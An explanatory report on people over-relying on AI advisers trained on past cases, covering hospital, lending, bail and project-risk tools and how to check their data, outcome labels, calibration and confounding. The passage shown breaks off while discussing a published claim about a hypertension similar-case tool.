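# Over-reliance on AI advisers that learn from past cases, and how to validate their advice

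## What these advisers are and what over-reliance on them means

In this report, an adviser is any artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns from recorded past cases and their outcomes and gives a user predictions or recommendations about new cases. The user still makes the decision. A hospital's adviser may learn from earlier patients to estimate how likely a new patient is to deteriorate overnight. A lender's may learn from repaid and unpaid loans, and a builder's from problems on earlier projects. Courts and child welfare agencies also use such systems. When a user accepts advice that is wrong, researchers call it over-reliance. Most of the evidence about over-reliance comes from medicine.

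A prediction is a statement of how likely an outcome is in a given case, such as a patient's 20% chance of returning to hospital within 30 days. A recommendation is a statement that one action is better than another in a given case, for example that the patient would do better with a second drug than without it. A user can have a sound prediction and still not know what to do, because a 20% chance of readmission doesn't show whether a home visit would lower it. Recommending is harder because the adviser has to estimate what would happen under each of two actions, and the record of any past case shows what happened under only one.

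In practice, it can be hard to separate describing past cases from recommending a treatment. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, has a tool called Best Care Choices for My Patient. In a leaflet for hospitals, Epic (2023) described it as showing "what's worked best for similar patients". This amounts to a recommendation, since "worked" credits the treatment with the outcome. On a later web page, *Cosmos*, Epic says more mildly that the tool shows how similar patients responded to the treatments a doctor is considering. A doctor with a patient in the room will probably take either description as advice on what to prescribe.

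### Four kinds of adviser

A risk score is a single number that represents how likely a particular outcome is. Its developers fit a formula to past cases, and software applies the formula to each new case. One example is Epic's Deterioration Index, which warns that a hospital patient may be getting worse. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reported on a study at an American hospital group in which mortality fell by 18% when the index automatically alerted an emergency team. The index only makes predictions, so the 18% reflects both the predictions and the team's response. A hospital that installed the score without arranging a response would have no reason to expect the same reduction.

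A similar-case comparison selects the past cases most like the new one (the similar-case cohort) and shows what happened to them. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Digital Health Frontier Column* describes one for cancer care, CODE-M, meant for patients who no longer have a clear standard treatment option.

The same idea works outside medicine. Erfani (2023), in *Data-Driven Risk Modeling for Infrastructure Projects Using Artificial Intelligence Techniques*, collected the risk registers of more than 70 large American transport projects. A risk register lists what might go wrong on a project. The project team draws it up early on, usually in a workshop of experts. Teams describe the same risk in different words, so Erfani used a language model to match entries by meaning, then built a starting list for a new project from the risks that recurred in similar past projects. In tests on five projects, the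 starting lists contained about two thirds of the risks they should have (a recall of over 66%). The F1 score, which averages recall with precision (the share of listed risks that belong on the list), was 0.59. This implies a precision of a little over 50%, so nearly half the suggested risks did not belong.

Erfani found that only about 65% of the risks that teams identified at the start occurred. An adviser trained on risk registers therefore learns largely what earlier teams worried about, which only partly overlaps with what went wrong.

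A learned decision policy recommends actions directly. Its developers train it on recorded cases, each a sequence of states and the actions people took in them, ending in an outcome that the developers have scored as good or bad. From these cases the system estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the expected outcome if a user takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses well afterwards. It then recommends the action with the highest value. In intensive care, for example, it might recommend a dose of fluid every few hours. The user may see only the recommendation, with no prediction to check it against.

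A generative model of case histories uses the same techniques as chatbots. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) turned each patient's record into a sequence of coded events (diagnoses, drug orders, laboratory results, the passage of time) and trained a model called Comet to predict the next event from those before it. Given a new patient's history, Comet adds one event after another until it has produced a possible future. It repeats this many times, and if $k$ of $n$ simulated futures contain a stroke, the predicted probability of a stroke is $k/n$.

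Because the risk estimate is a simple fraction of simulated futures, it is coarse for rare outcomes. Waxler and colleagues simulated 60 futures per patient when they tested Comet on first-time diagnoses in the general population. With 60 futures, the smallest estimate above zero is 1 in 60, about 1.7%, but each disease in that test occurred in fewer than 1.5% of patients. Predictions for these diseases were especially sensitive to the number of simulations.

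The simulated futures also include doctors' actions, because the records do. A model of this kind may raise its estimate of a patient's cancer risk partly because the doctor has begun ordering tests for suspected cancer. Waxler and colleagues say their analysis cannot separate this effect from a true early warning.

### Inside a similar-case tool

The "precision cohort" tool, published in 2021, is a good example because each of its steps is visible. It drew on more than 20 years of records covering about 2.5 million patients of one health-care provider in eastern Massachusetts. The developers built versions for three chronic conditions, and the one described here is for hypertension, or high blood pressure.

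Each entry in the record is a decision point, an office visit at which the patient's blood pressure was out of control and the doctor therefore had an occasion to change the treatment. One patient may have several decision points. For each, the developers recorded the patient's condition and current drugs before the visit, what the doctor then did, and whether the blood pressure was under control in a follow-up period. They dropped any decision point with a missing value.

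Next they chose which facts about a patient to use. Clinicians listed every variable in the treatment guidelines that is relevant to the choice of drug. Software also generated thousands of candidate variables from the records, fitted 200 statistical models, each on a random three-quarters of the data, and kept the variables that at least 150 of the models had selected. Clinicians then removed the ones that made no physiological sense.

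With that in place, the tool runs during the visit. For one patient whom the developers use as an illustration, it began with about 733,000 past decision points. First it kept only those that matched the patient exactly on a few filter variables, such as age band and current drugs. About 130,000 remained. Many of these were still not very similar to the patient, so the tool ranked them by a learned measure of distance:

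$$D(x_i, x_j) = \sqrt{(x_i - x_j)^T\, W W^T (x_i - x_j)}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the lists of variables for two decision points, and $W$ is a table of weights. If $WW^T$ left every variable unchanged, $D$ would be ordinary straight-line distance, and a difference in one variable would count as much as the same difference in any other. The learned weights make some differences count more and others less. Suppose the weight on kidney function is 4 and the weight on height is 0.25, and two patients differ by one unit on each. The distance is $\sqrt{4 + 0.25}$, or about 2.06, nearly all of it due to the difference in kidney function.

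The weights are learned from a separate training set of 50,000 decision points. They are chosen so that neighbouring cases tend to share an outcome and cases with the opposite outcome are further away. "Similar" in this tool therefore means similar in the ways that were associated with blood pressure control in these records. This is narrower than a doctor's sense that two patients are alike, and the developers had to learn new weights for each disease.

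The ranking then needs a cut-off. A larger cohort gives steadier percentages but includes less similar cases, and the patients whose doctors changed the treatment start to differ from those whose doctors did not. To measure this imbalance, the developers took the difference between the two groups' averages on each variable and divided it by that variable's spread. In the illustration, they chose a cut-off that kept this figure below 0.03, which left about 15,000 decision points.

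Finally, the tool groups the 15,000 patients by what their doctor did and computes the share of each group whose blood pressure came under control. It then tests whether each share differs from that of the "no change" group by more than chance would explain. The doctor sees a diagram with one band per treatment, dark green where control was significantly better than with no change and dark red where it was significantly worse. Two patients over 60 on the same drug, lisinopril, can get different diagrams. For one patient, adding either amlodipine or a thiazide diuretic was significantly better than no change, while for another, only one particular thiazide was significantly better.

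When applied to every past decision point, the tool found at least one significantly better option in 75% of the hypertension cases. Doctors had left the drugs unchanged in 81% of them. Doctors may have been missing something most of the time, but these figures don't establish that. The records held no dosages, so a doctor who doubled the dose is counted under "no change". Patients who got a second drug may also have differed from those who did not in ways the records leave out, a problem that affects every comparison of this type and is covered in a later section. The developers say that the analysis supplements guidelines and does not recommend actions, but a dark green band makes that distinction hard to keep in mind.

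The cohorts also shrink quickly for unusual patients. The ten most common combinations of filter variables covered 40% of the hypertension decision points, while about 70% of the combinations had fewer than five decision points each.

### Where such tools are in use

Epic has applied the same idea on a much larger scale. Its Cosmos database pools de-identified records of more than 300 million patients from health systems that use its software, and only organisations that contribute data can use the tools built on it. Epic's *‘Best Care’ Will Use Real-World Data from Cosmos for Clinical Decision Support* (2022) announced a pilot that would begin with hypertension.

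According to the latest figures, from the company's annual meeting in August 2026, Best Care Choices was live at nearly 60 organisations (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, 2026). This means doctors there can open the tool, but the figure doesn't measure how often they do or how often it changes a prescription. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) adds that these early adopters had sometimes found that the most common drug was not the best one for a certain type of patient.

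A second tool, Look-Alikes, had 25,000 uses in a year. Epic says Cosmos includes 2,336 hospitals, so that is about eleven uses per hospital, and the average would be lower if clinics were counted. The low number is less surprising because the tool is meant for rare conditions and unexplained symptoms. It finds similar patients and puts the doctor in touch with others who have treated them, so the advice comes from a colleague rather than the software.

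Curiosity is Epic's newer name for Comet, its generative model of case histories. Fierce Healthcare reported that 20 organisations were working to validate it and that Epic planned to release it in its record software in March 2027. Epic says it will evaluate the model case by case before putting it into any daily workflow.

Waxler and colleagues trained Comet on 115 billion events from 118 million patients and tested it on 78 tasks. On most of them, it matched or beat models built for that one task. For example, given one randomly chosen patient who was readmitted within 30 days and one who wasn't, Comet gave the readmitted patient the higher risk 77% of the time, compared with 72% for the best specialised model. Comet did worse than the specialised models at predicting heart attacks, strokes and similar outcomes in patients treated for high cholesterol, and the researchers don't know why.

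A more recent preprint, *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model*, tested Curiosity on adults whom emergency departments had sent home with abdominal pain. Fierce Healthcare reports that the sample included 3,000 patients and that Curiosity was better than a conventional model at predicting which return visits would end in admission. The study was retrospective and used visits from 2022, so no doctor acted on the predictions. It provides evidence about how accurate the predictions are, but not about how people will use them.

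### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Reliance in this sense is behavior that an observer can count. Trust is an attitude, and it can easily differ from reliance. For example, someone may distrust a system but follow its advice because there is no time to do otherwise.

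Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. It is one cause of over-reliance, but over-reliance can occur without it. For example, a new loan officer may know that the adviser is right 95% of the time and that her own judgement is right 70% of the time. If she cannot tell which advice is wrong, following all of it is sensible, but she will still accept wrong advice in 5 cases out of 100. This counts as over-reliance because the definition is based on results, not on whether the user was careless.

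We can tell whether someone relies on an adviser only if we know what they thought before they saw the advice. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and the user's first judgement differs from the advice, one of the two must be right. The user either switches to the advice or keeps their first judgement, so there are four possible results.

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
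| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct reliance on the adviser |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps first judgement | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps first judgement | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |

Two rates follow from the table. The first is how often users switched to the advice when their first judgement was wrong and the advice was right. The second is how often they kept their first judgement when it was right and the advice was wrong. Someone who always follows the adviser scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. A good user scores high on both, which takes some ability to tell good advice from bad.

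The table leaves out cases in which the first judgement and the advice agree, because they don't show whether the user relied on the advice. If both are right, the final decision will be right whether the user studied the advice, followed it blindly or never read it. If both are wrong, the user would most likely have gone wrong without an adviser. Two loan officers could each end up agreeing with the adviser on 90 applications out of 100, even though only one of them relied on it. The first reached all 90 verdicts on his own and changed nothing, while the second agreed on 60 at first and then switched on 30 of the remaining 40.

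Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 experiments used an older way of counting, under which a user who starts wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong has over-relied. Another 10 left such cases out, so over-reliance rates from the two groups can't be compared. Most of the experiments had people commit to an answer before showing them the advice. But an organisation whose software displays the advice as soon as the case opens has no record of the user's first judgement, so it can't fill in the table.

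### Base rates and calibration

The definitions above assume that advice is either right or wrong. In a single case, a prediction that a patient has a 20% risk of returning to hospital is neither, because it allows for both outcomes. Such predictions can only be judged over many cases, and doing so requires two ideas.

The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a whole class of cases. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports a study of a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in children at emergency departments. There were 189 cases of sepsis among 166,943 visits, a base rate of about 0.11%. Of the children the score flagged, 3% had sepsis, so 97 in 100 alerts were false even though a flagged child's risk was more than 25 times the average.

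Much of that comes from the base rate. Even a far better score that caught all 189 cases and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other children would raise about 1,670 false alerts, and only about one flagged child in ten would have sepsis. A low base rate can also make an adviser look better than it is. The study found that 99% of the children without an alert were free of sepsis, but a system that never raised an alert would have done at least as well on that measure.

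Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. If an adviser gives each of 500 loan applicants a 20% risk of default, about 100 of them should default. If 200 do, the adviser understates the risk for such applicants, and a lender who accepts the 20% figure is over-relying on the adviser, even though no single default proves the figure wrong. Calibration is usually checked with a plot. Waxler and colleagues sorted patients into equal-sized groups by predicted probability and plotted each group's average prediction against the share who had the outcome. Points on the diagonal mean perfect calibration, and Comet's points for the number of hospital and office visits in the coming year lay close to it.

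Good calibration is not enough to make an adviser useful. One that gave every child in the sepsis study a risk of 0.11% would be perfectly calibrated for that group of children, but it could not distinguish sick children from well ones. An adviser can also be well calibrated across all cases while overstating risk for one group of patients and understating it for another. Waxler and colleagues did not check calibration within subgroups of patients.

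## Checking which past cases the adviser learned from

Developers can check an adviser's calibration only on cases with recorded outcomes, which may differ from the cases a user will face. Before adopting an adviser, a user should therefore ask its supplier which cases are in the record, which are missing, what counted as the outcome, how many of the cases resemble the user's own, and how old they are. It is best to ask in that order, because even a million similar cases are of little use if nobody saw how the riskiest of them turned out.

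### Which cases are in the record

A good description of the past cases covers where they came from, which years they span, what rule selected them, and how many the rule excluded. The precision cohort tool's developers published most of this information. The tool learned from office visits, so it has little data on people who rarely see a doctor. It also needed a follow-up result for each visit, so a patient who felt dizzy on a new drug and never came back would probably not be in the data. Leaving out such patients would make the drug look better than it was.

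Pooling records from several providers would give a larger sample, but the developers warn that it could introduce new differences between patients that distort the comparison.

If a supplier answers only with a total, such as "300 million patients", a children's hospital still can't tell how many of them were children, and a rural clinic can't tell how many lived two hours from a specialist.

### Cases whose outcomes nobody saw

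Some outcomes are missing because an earlier decision prevented anyone from seeing them. Researchers call this problem "selective labels", where a label is the recorded outcome that an adviser learns to predict.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, approves 600 and sees 30 defaults. The default rate among approved applicants is 5%, but the lender doesn't know what the other 400 would have done. If none of them would have defaulted, the rate for all 1,000 is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. If all of them would have, it is 430 in 1,000, or 43%. More generally, if the lender approves a share $a$ of applicants and a share $d$ of those default, the default rate $r$ for all applicants satisfies

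$$ad \;\le\; r \;\le\; ad + (1 - a)$$

The width of this range is $1-a$, the share of applicants the lender turned down, and doesn't depend on the number of applications. A lender with a million applications and the same approval rate would still have a range 40 percentage points wide.

If we assumed that rejected applicants are at least as risky as approved ones, the bottom of the range would rise to 5%. But we would be trusting that the loan officers chose well, and lenders often buy an adviser because they doubt this.

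The approved cases can also mislead. Suppose officers approved people with low incomes only when an employer vouched for them in person, but nobody recorded this. Most of those borrowers repaid. An adviser trained on these cases would learn that a low income carries little risk and would give good scores to low-income applicants whom no employer had vouched for. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. It adds that borrowers probably also use private information when they decide whether to accept the terms. A loan therefore enters the record only after both the lender and the borrower have made a choice.

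Bail works in a similar way. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how a judge decides whether to set bail and at what amount, and the defendant then pays or doesn't. Only defendants released before trial can miss a court date. In hospitals, test results exist only for patients a doctor chose to test.

A lender should worry if the developers answer "we trained it on every loan you have made", because those loans are only the 600 selected cases. It would be better if they gave the number of applications and the approval rate for each type of applicant, and explained what they did about the people who were turned away.

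### What studies of bail did about the gap

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) introduces contraction, a way to compare an algorithm with human decision-makers without guessing the missing outcomes. It requires several decision-makers who receive comparable cases and differ in leniency.

Suppose the lender's 1,000 applicants above went to a strict loan officer, and another 1,000, assigned at random, went to a lenient officer who approved 800 and saw 64 defaults. The adviser ranks the lenient officer's 800 borrowers by risk, and the lender removes the riskiest 200, leaving 600 approvals out of 1,000, the same rate as the strict officer's. All 600 have known outcomes, so the lender can simply count the defaults. If there are 20, the adviser has done better than the strict officer, who had 30.

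The lenient officer's figures also narrow the range. With 64 defaults and 200 unknown outcomes, the default rate for her applicants lies between 6.4% and 26.4%. The lender assigned applicants at random, so the strict officer's applicants should default at about the same rate.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used this approach on bail decisions in New York City, where defendants are assigned to stricter or more lenient judges more or less at random. Judges see things that aren't in the data. If they jail every teenager who is in a gang, and the data don't include gang membership, released teenagers may be less risky than jailed ones who look identical on paper. An algorithm trained on the released group would then seem better than it is.

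The researchers got around this by noticing that they lacked outcomes only when the algorithm would release someone a judge had jailed. When the algorithm would jail someone a judge had released, they knew what that person went on to do. So they took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, let the algorithm pick more of them to jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges.

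In their best-known estimates, which came from simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Such policies would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to use data on released defendants with similar records to estimate what those people would have done. This brings back some of the uncertainty that contraction avoids. They tested how the results changed if jailed defendants were riskier than they looked, but no court had used the algorithm.

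Contraction, which *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls a heuristic, provides no information about cases that even the most lenient decision-maker rejects. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some offenders may not be eligible for bail, so a correction that assumes every case had some chance of release will fail. It instead proposes that when experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, developers treat the outcome as bad. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they know such cases tend to turn out badly. But if all of a bank's officers turn down applicants from one district out of prejudice, the method would record defaults that never happened.

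Disagreement among past decision-makers is therefore useful. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues this about screening job applicants. Inconsistent recruiters sometimes accept candidates of a kind they usually reject, and an algorithm can learn from how those candidates do. In his model, an algorithm can remove the recruiters' biases only if their decisions were inconsistent enough. Otherwise, it repeats or worsens the biases.

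Newer statistical methods have not removed the difficulty. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers when the decision-maker saw more than the record contains. To get a single answer, it assumes that the recorded facts account for which outcomes are missing and that every kind of case had some chance of being observed. If a supplier quotes a single accuracy figure, the user should ask whether it rests on the same assumptions.

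A lender can also collect some of the missing outcomes. Suppose it approves a random 40 of the 400 applicants it would normally reject, and 12 of them default. That suggests a default rate of about 30% among the 400, and so about 15% among all 1,000. Allowing for chance in a sample of 40, the overall rate is probably between 10% and 21%. The lender has taken on 12 bad loans to narrow the range from 3% to 43%. Courts and hospitals have less freedom to experiment like this. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that high stakes make careful evaluation essential but also harder to carry out.

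### What was recorded as the outcome

Even a complete record of past cases may not include the outcome a user cares about. That outcome is often hard to measure, so developers train the adviser on a proxy, a substitute that is easier to measure.

The best-known example is a commercial risk score that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra help with complex health needs. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The score used insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year. At the hospital they studied, patients in the top 3% of scores automatically became candidates for the programme.

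The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, so they could compare people who had the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its calibration against cost would have revealed little wrong. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for White patients. Black patients had less access to care, and their lower spending was scored as better health. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

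The researchers then contacted the developer, which found the same pattern in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a new outcome that combined predicted cost with predicted health. At equal scores, this reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%. The test used existing records, so it doesn't show which patients hospitals went on to select.

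Nobody could have found this problem by looking at costs alone. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that observational data can't by themselves show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from a biased label. But researchers can sometimes compare the label with another measure of health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions. A user should ask whether the supplier has made such a comparison.

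*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that giving an algorithm more variables can make it worse at predicting the real outcome when it is trained on a proxy. Developers often include every variable they have because they expect useful ones to help and useless ones to do no harm. Suppose an adviser for a court predicts arrest as a proxy for crime. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, a person's address will help predict arrest even if it has little to do with whether they commit crimes. Including the address can then improve predictions of arrest while making predictions of crime worse.

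A good answer to the question about outcomes names a database field and a period, such as "total billed cost over the next 12 months", rather than a goal, such as "the score measures need". *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, goes further by recommending that a dataset's documentation explain who chose the labels and how they generated them, and identify any proxies. Its example of a proxy is health-care cost used to estimate need.

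### How many cases resemble the new one

An adviser with millions of records may have very few that are relevant to a particular case. The precision cohort tool's hypertension data fell into 32,656 groups with the same filter variables, and 70% of those groups had fewer than five decision points each.

Together, these small groups contain at most about 91,000 of the roughly 733,000 decision points, or one in eight. The tool therefore has many close matches for most patients but almost none for a minority. That minority probably includes many patients on unusual combinations of drugs, for whom a doctor would most want advice.

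The number of relevant past cases falls again when a doctor asks about a particular treatment. The hypertension records contained 3,966 different treatment decisions, and 60% of them occurred only once.

Small numbers are especially deceptive when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a supplier reports that 40 similar patients had a treatment and none came to harm. If the true rate of harm is $p$ and the patients are independent of one another, the probability that all $n$ of them escape harm is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this probability to 5%:

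$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 40 patients it gives 7.5%, and solving the equation exactly gives 7.2%. A treatment that harms about one patient in 14 could therefore harm none of 40. It takes about 300 cases without harm to rule out a rate above 1%. The approximation is inaccurate for very small groups, but the exact equation still works. It gives 53% for four cases, so finding no harm in one of the small hypertension groups rules out very little.

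The calculation also gives too low an upper limit if the cases are not independent, as when one patient contributes several decision points. If 40 harmless visits came from only 10 patients, and each patient's visits tended to turn out the same way, the upper limit would be closer to 26% than to 7%.

A user should be wary of a percentage without a count, such as "92% of similar patients improved". The supplier should be able to say how many cases each figure for each action is based on, and the minimum number of cases the software needs to show a figure.

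### How old the cases are

Older records add cases, but they also add treatments and habits that people have since abandoned. The precision cohort developers tried to limit this by including only drugs that the current guidelines approved and by restricting how far back the records went. For hypertension, they went back to the publication of the national guideline then in use. For diabetes and high cholesterol, they used the most recent ten years. They acknowledge that the data may still contain outdated treatment information.

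Very recent cases have the opposite problem, because their outcomes may not have happened yet. Suppose 2 in every 100 borrowers default in each year of a five-year loan, so that 10 in 100 eventually default. Among loans made one year ago, only 2 in 100 will have defaulted. If developers train an adviser on those loans and count the other 98 as successes, it will understate the risk of default by a factor of five.

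If developers say only that they update the data continuously, their answer is incomplete, because the user also needs to know how long they followed each case and how they counted cases that were still open. Even a good answer won't stay true indefinitely, since new cases after adoption can gradually come to differ from those the adviser learned from.

### Failures and near misses that nobody wrote down

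In construction, software and engineering, the record of past cases is often a collection of written lessons from earlier projects. Abdellatif, Capretz and Ho (2019), in *Automatic Recall of Software Lessons Learned for Software Project Managers*, distinguish lessons learned, which can include failures, from best practices, which capture only successes. They report that managers rarely look at lessons-learned databases, partly because searching them is slow. They used a project's own list of risks and problems as search terms to retrieve relevant lessons for the manager automatically. This method was about 70% accurate, measured by whether relevant lessons appeared near the top of the results.

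The test used 212 lessons from 30 software projects, or about seven per project. More than seven things probably went wrong, or nearly did, on many of those projects. Which ones end up in a database like this likely depends on who had time to write and who was willing to admit a mistake. Near misses are especially easy to leave out because nobody has to explain a loss.

Even a recorded failure may be of limited use. In the format that Abdellatif and colleagues describe, a lesson consists of the context, the problem or opportunity, and a recommendation. One example recommends starting visa applications four to five weeks before staff have to be at a customer's site. The format has no field for how many later projects followed the recommendation or whether it helped. With better search, more managers would find such lessons, but they still wouldn't know which ones work.

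A more basic defect of a library of successes is that it doesn't show how often failed projects used the same practices. Suppose a contractor's library describes 50 successful projects, 40 of which brought in suppliers at the design stage, but the contractor also had 50 failed projects that nobody wrote up. Whether the 40 successes are a reason to bring in suppliers that early depends on how many of the failures did the same.

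| Failed projects that used the practice | Success rate with the practice | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | 80% (40 of 50) | 20% (10 of 50) |
| 40 of 50 | 50% (40 of 80) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| 48 of 50 | 45% (40 of 88) | 83% (10 of 12) |

If the library contains only successful projects, an adviser that learned from it can report only that successful projects tend to involve suppliers early. The library would look the same whether early involvement helped, harmed or made no difference. Adding the failed projects would make it possible to compare success rates with and without the practice, though confounding could still make the practice look more helpful than it is, for example if better-funded projects were more likely to use it.

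Risk registers are more informative if the organisation keeps later versions as well as the first, since only the later ones show which risks occurred. Erfani also found that projects went better when the team kept monitoring and identifying risks after work had begun. A long register may therefore indicate a careful team. An adviser that treated the number of recorded risks as a measure of trouble would underrate some of the better-run projects.

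### Documents to request

- A description of the data with its sources, dates and rules for including cases, and the number of cases removed at each step.
- The number of cases with no visible outcome because of an earlier decision, with approval, release or testing rates for each type of case and each decision-maker.
- The exact definition of the outcome, including the database field and the follow-up period, and any comparison with a second measure of the same thing.
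- The number of cases behind each action for the user's most common types of case and for the rare ones that matter most, and the minimum below which the software shows no figure.
- The age of the cases, and the rule for counting those whose outcomes were not yet known.
- For project databases, the files on failed and cancelled projects, the final risk registers and any near-miss reports.
- A completed bias checklist. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, written with hospital readmission models in mind, sets out definitions, examples and questions that a user could adapt.

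## Checking whether past outcomes support the recommended action

An adviser can learn from complete and well-documented records, predict outcomes accurately, and still recommend the wrong action. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known example, from the 1990s. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk below that of other patients. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent them home without that care.

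Testing the model on more past patients would not have exposed the mistake, because hospitals had sent those asthma patients to intensive care too. The model was right about the risk of death under usual care, but the hospital needed to know the risk if patients were sent home. The researchers noticed the mistake only because the model's rules were readable. A neural network was more accurate on the same data, but they chose not to use it on patients because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

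### How a worse treatment can look better

The asthma rule is an example of confounding, where a difference between groups of cases affects both the action taken and the outcome, making the action look better or worse than it is. Confounding can also reverse a comparison between two treatments. Suppose the records contain 1,000 patients who had treatment A and 1,000 who had treatment B.

| | Cured with A | Cured with B |
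|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 450 of 900 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All cases | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 760 of 1,000 (76%) |

A is better by 10 points for both mild and severe cases, but B looks better by 22 points overall because doctors gave A mostly to severe cases, which are harder to cure with either treatment. An adviser that compared only the overall results would recommend B for everyone, and for every 100 patients who switched from A to B, 10 fewer would recover.

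Matching corrects this by pairing each of the 100 mild patients on A with a mild patient on B, and each of the 100 severe patients on B with a severe patient on A. If the patients we pick are typical of their groups, A now cures 90 + 50 = 140 of 200 (70%) and B cures 80 + 40 = 120 of 200 (60%), so A's 10-point advantage reappears. However, this comparison uses only 400 of the 2,000 patients. Matching also needs some patients of each kind on each treatment. If no severe patient had ever received B, we could not learn from the records how B does in severe cases.

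With dozens of variables, hardly any two patients match on all of them, so analysts often use a propensity score, the estimated probability that a patient with given recorded characteristics receives a particular treatment. In the table, a mild patient has a 10% chance of receiving A and a severe patient has a 90% chance. Pairing patients with similar scores tends to balance the recorded characteristics across the two groups.

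None of this works if nobody recorded severity, and even an imperfect record helps less than one might expect. Suppose the severity code in the database is right for 80% of patients. Among patients coded as mild, A appears to cure 62% and B 79%. Among those coded as severe, the figures are 51% and 68%. B still looks better by about 17 points in both groups, even after the analyst adjusts for the recorded severity.

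A balance check like the precision cohort tool's wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it covers only variables in the record. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) points out that no statistic can show that the data include every confounder, so someone who knows the work has to judge that. It helps to ask the doctors why they choose A over B, and then look for those reasons in the list of variables. A lender comparing repayment plans should ask its staff the same question. If they offered the gentlest plan to borrowers who sounded desperate on the phone, and nobody recorded that, the plan will appear to have the worst results.

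### Picking the best of many

A second error can arise even without confounding. Suppose ten treatments each succeed in 50% of cases, and the similar-case cohort contains 50 patients on each. The observed success rates will vary by chance, so if the adviser displays the treatment with the highest rate, that rate will average about 61%.

To see where this number comes from, let $p$ be the true success rate and $n$ the number of cases per treatment. The observed rate for one treatment typically varies around $p$ by $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 7 percentage points here. The highest of ten such rates lies on average about 1.54 of these units above $p$:

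$$0.50 + 1.54\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.61$$

With 500 cases per treatment, the winner would show about 53%, and with 5,000, about 51%. The error therefore matters most for unusual patients, because their cohorts are small.

A test of statistical significance gives only partial protection. The precision cohort tool applies a stricter threshold when it compares more options, which makes it unlikely to mark a useless option as better. But a strict threshold exaggerates the benefit of the options that pass. Suppose one of ten treatments really succeeds in 55% of cases, against 50% for a large group with no change of treatment. With 50 cases, it would need an observed success rate of about 70% to pass the stricter test. The doctor would see either no significant benefit or a gain of at least about 20 points, when the real gain is 5.

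Developers can fix this by choosing the winner in one half of the records and measuring its success rate in the other half. In the example with ten equal treatments, the winner's success rate in the second half would average 50%. However, splitting the records doesn't remove confounding, because doctors chose treatments the same way in both halves.

### Would the best choice have controlled more patients' blood pressure?

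Both errors are relevant to a published claim about the precision cohort tool. In *Precision population analytics*, Tang, Miller and colleagues (2021) compared the outcomes of doctors' choices at past visits with the best result among similar patients. At 66.8% of the hypertension visits, another option had a significantly higher success rate than the one the doctor chose. They estimated that if doctors had always chosen the best option, 65.1% of patients would have had their blood pressure under control, compared with the actual 48.0%. The estimated gains were also large for diabetes (from 22.5% to 37.7%) and high cholesterol (from 31.7% to 75.3%).

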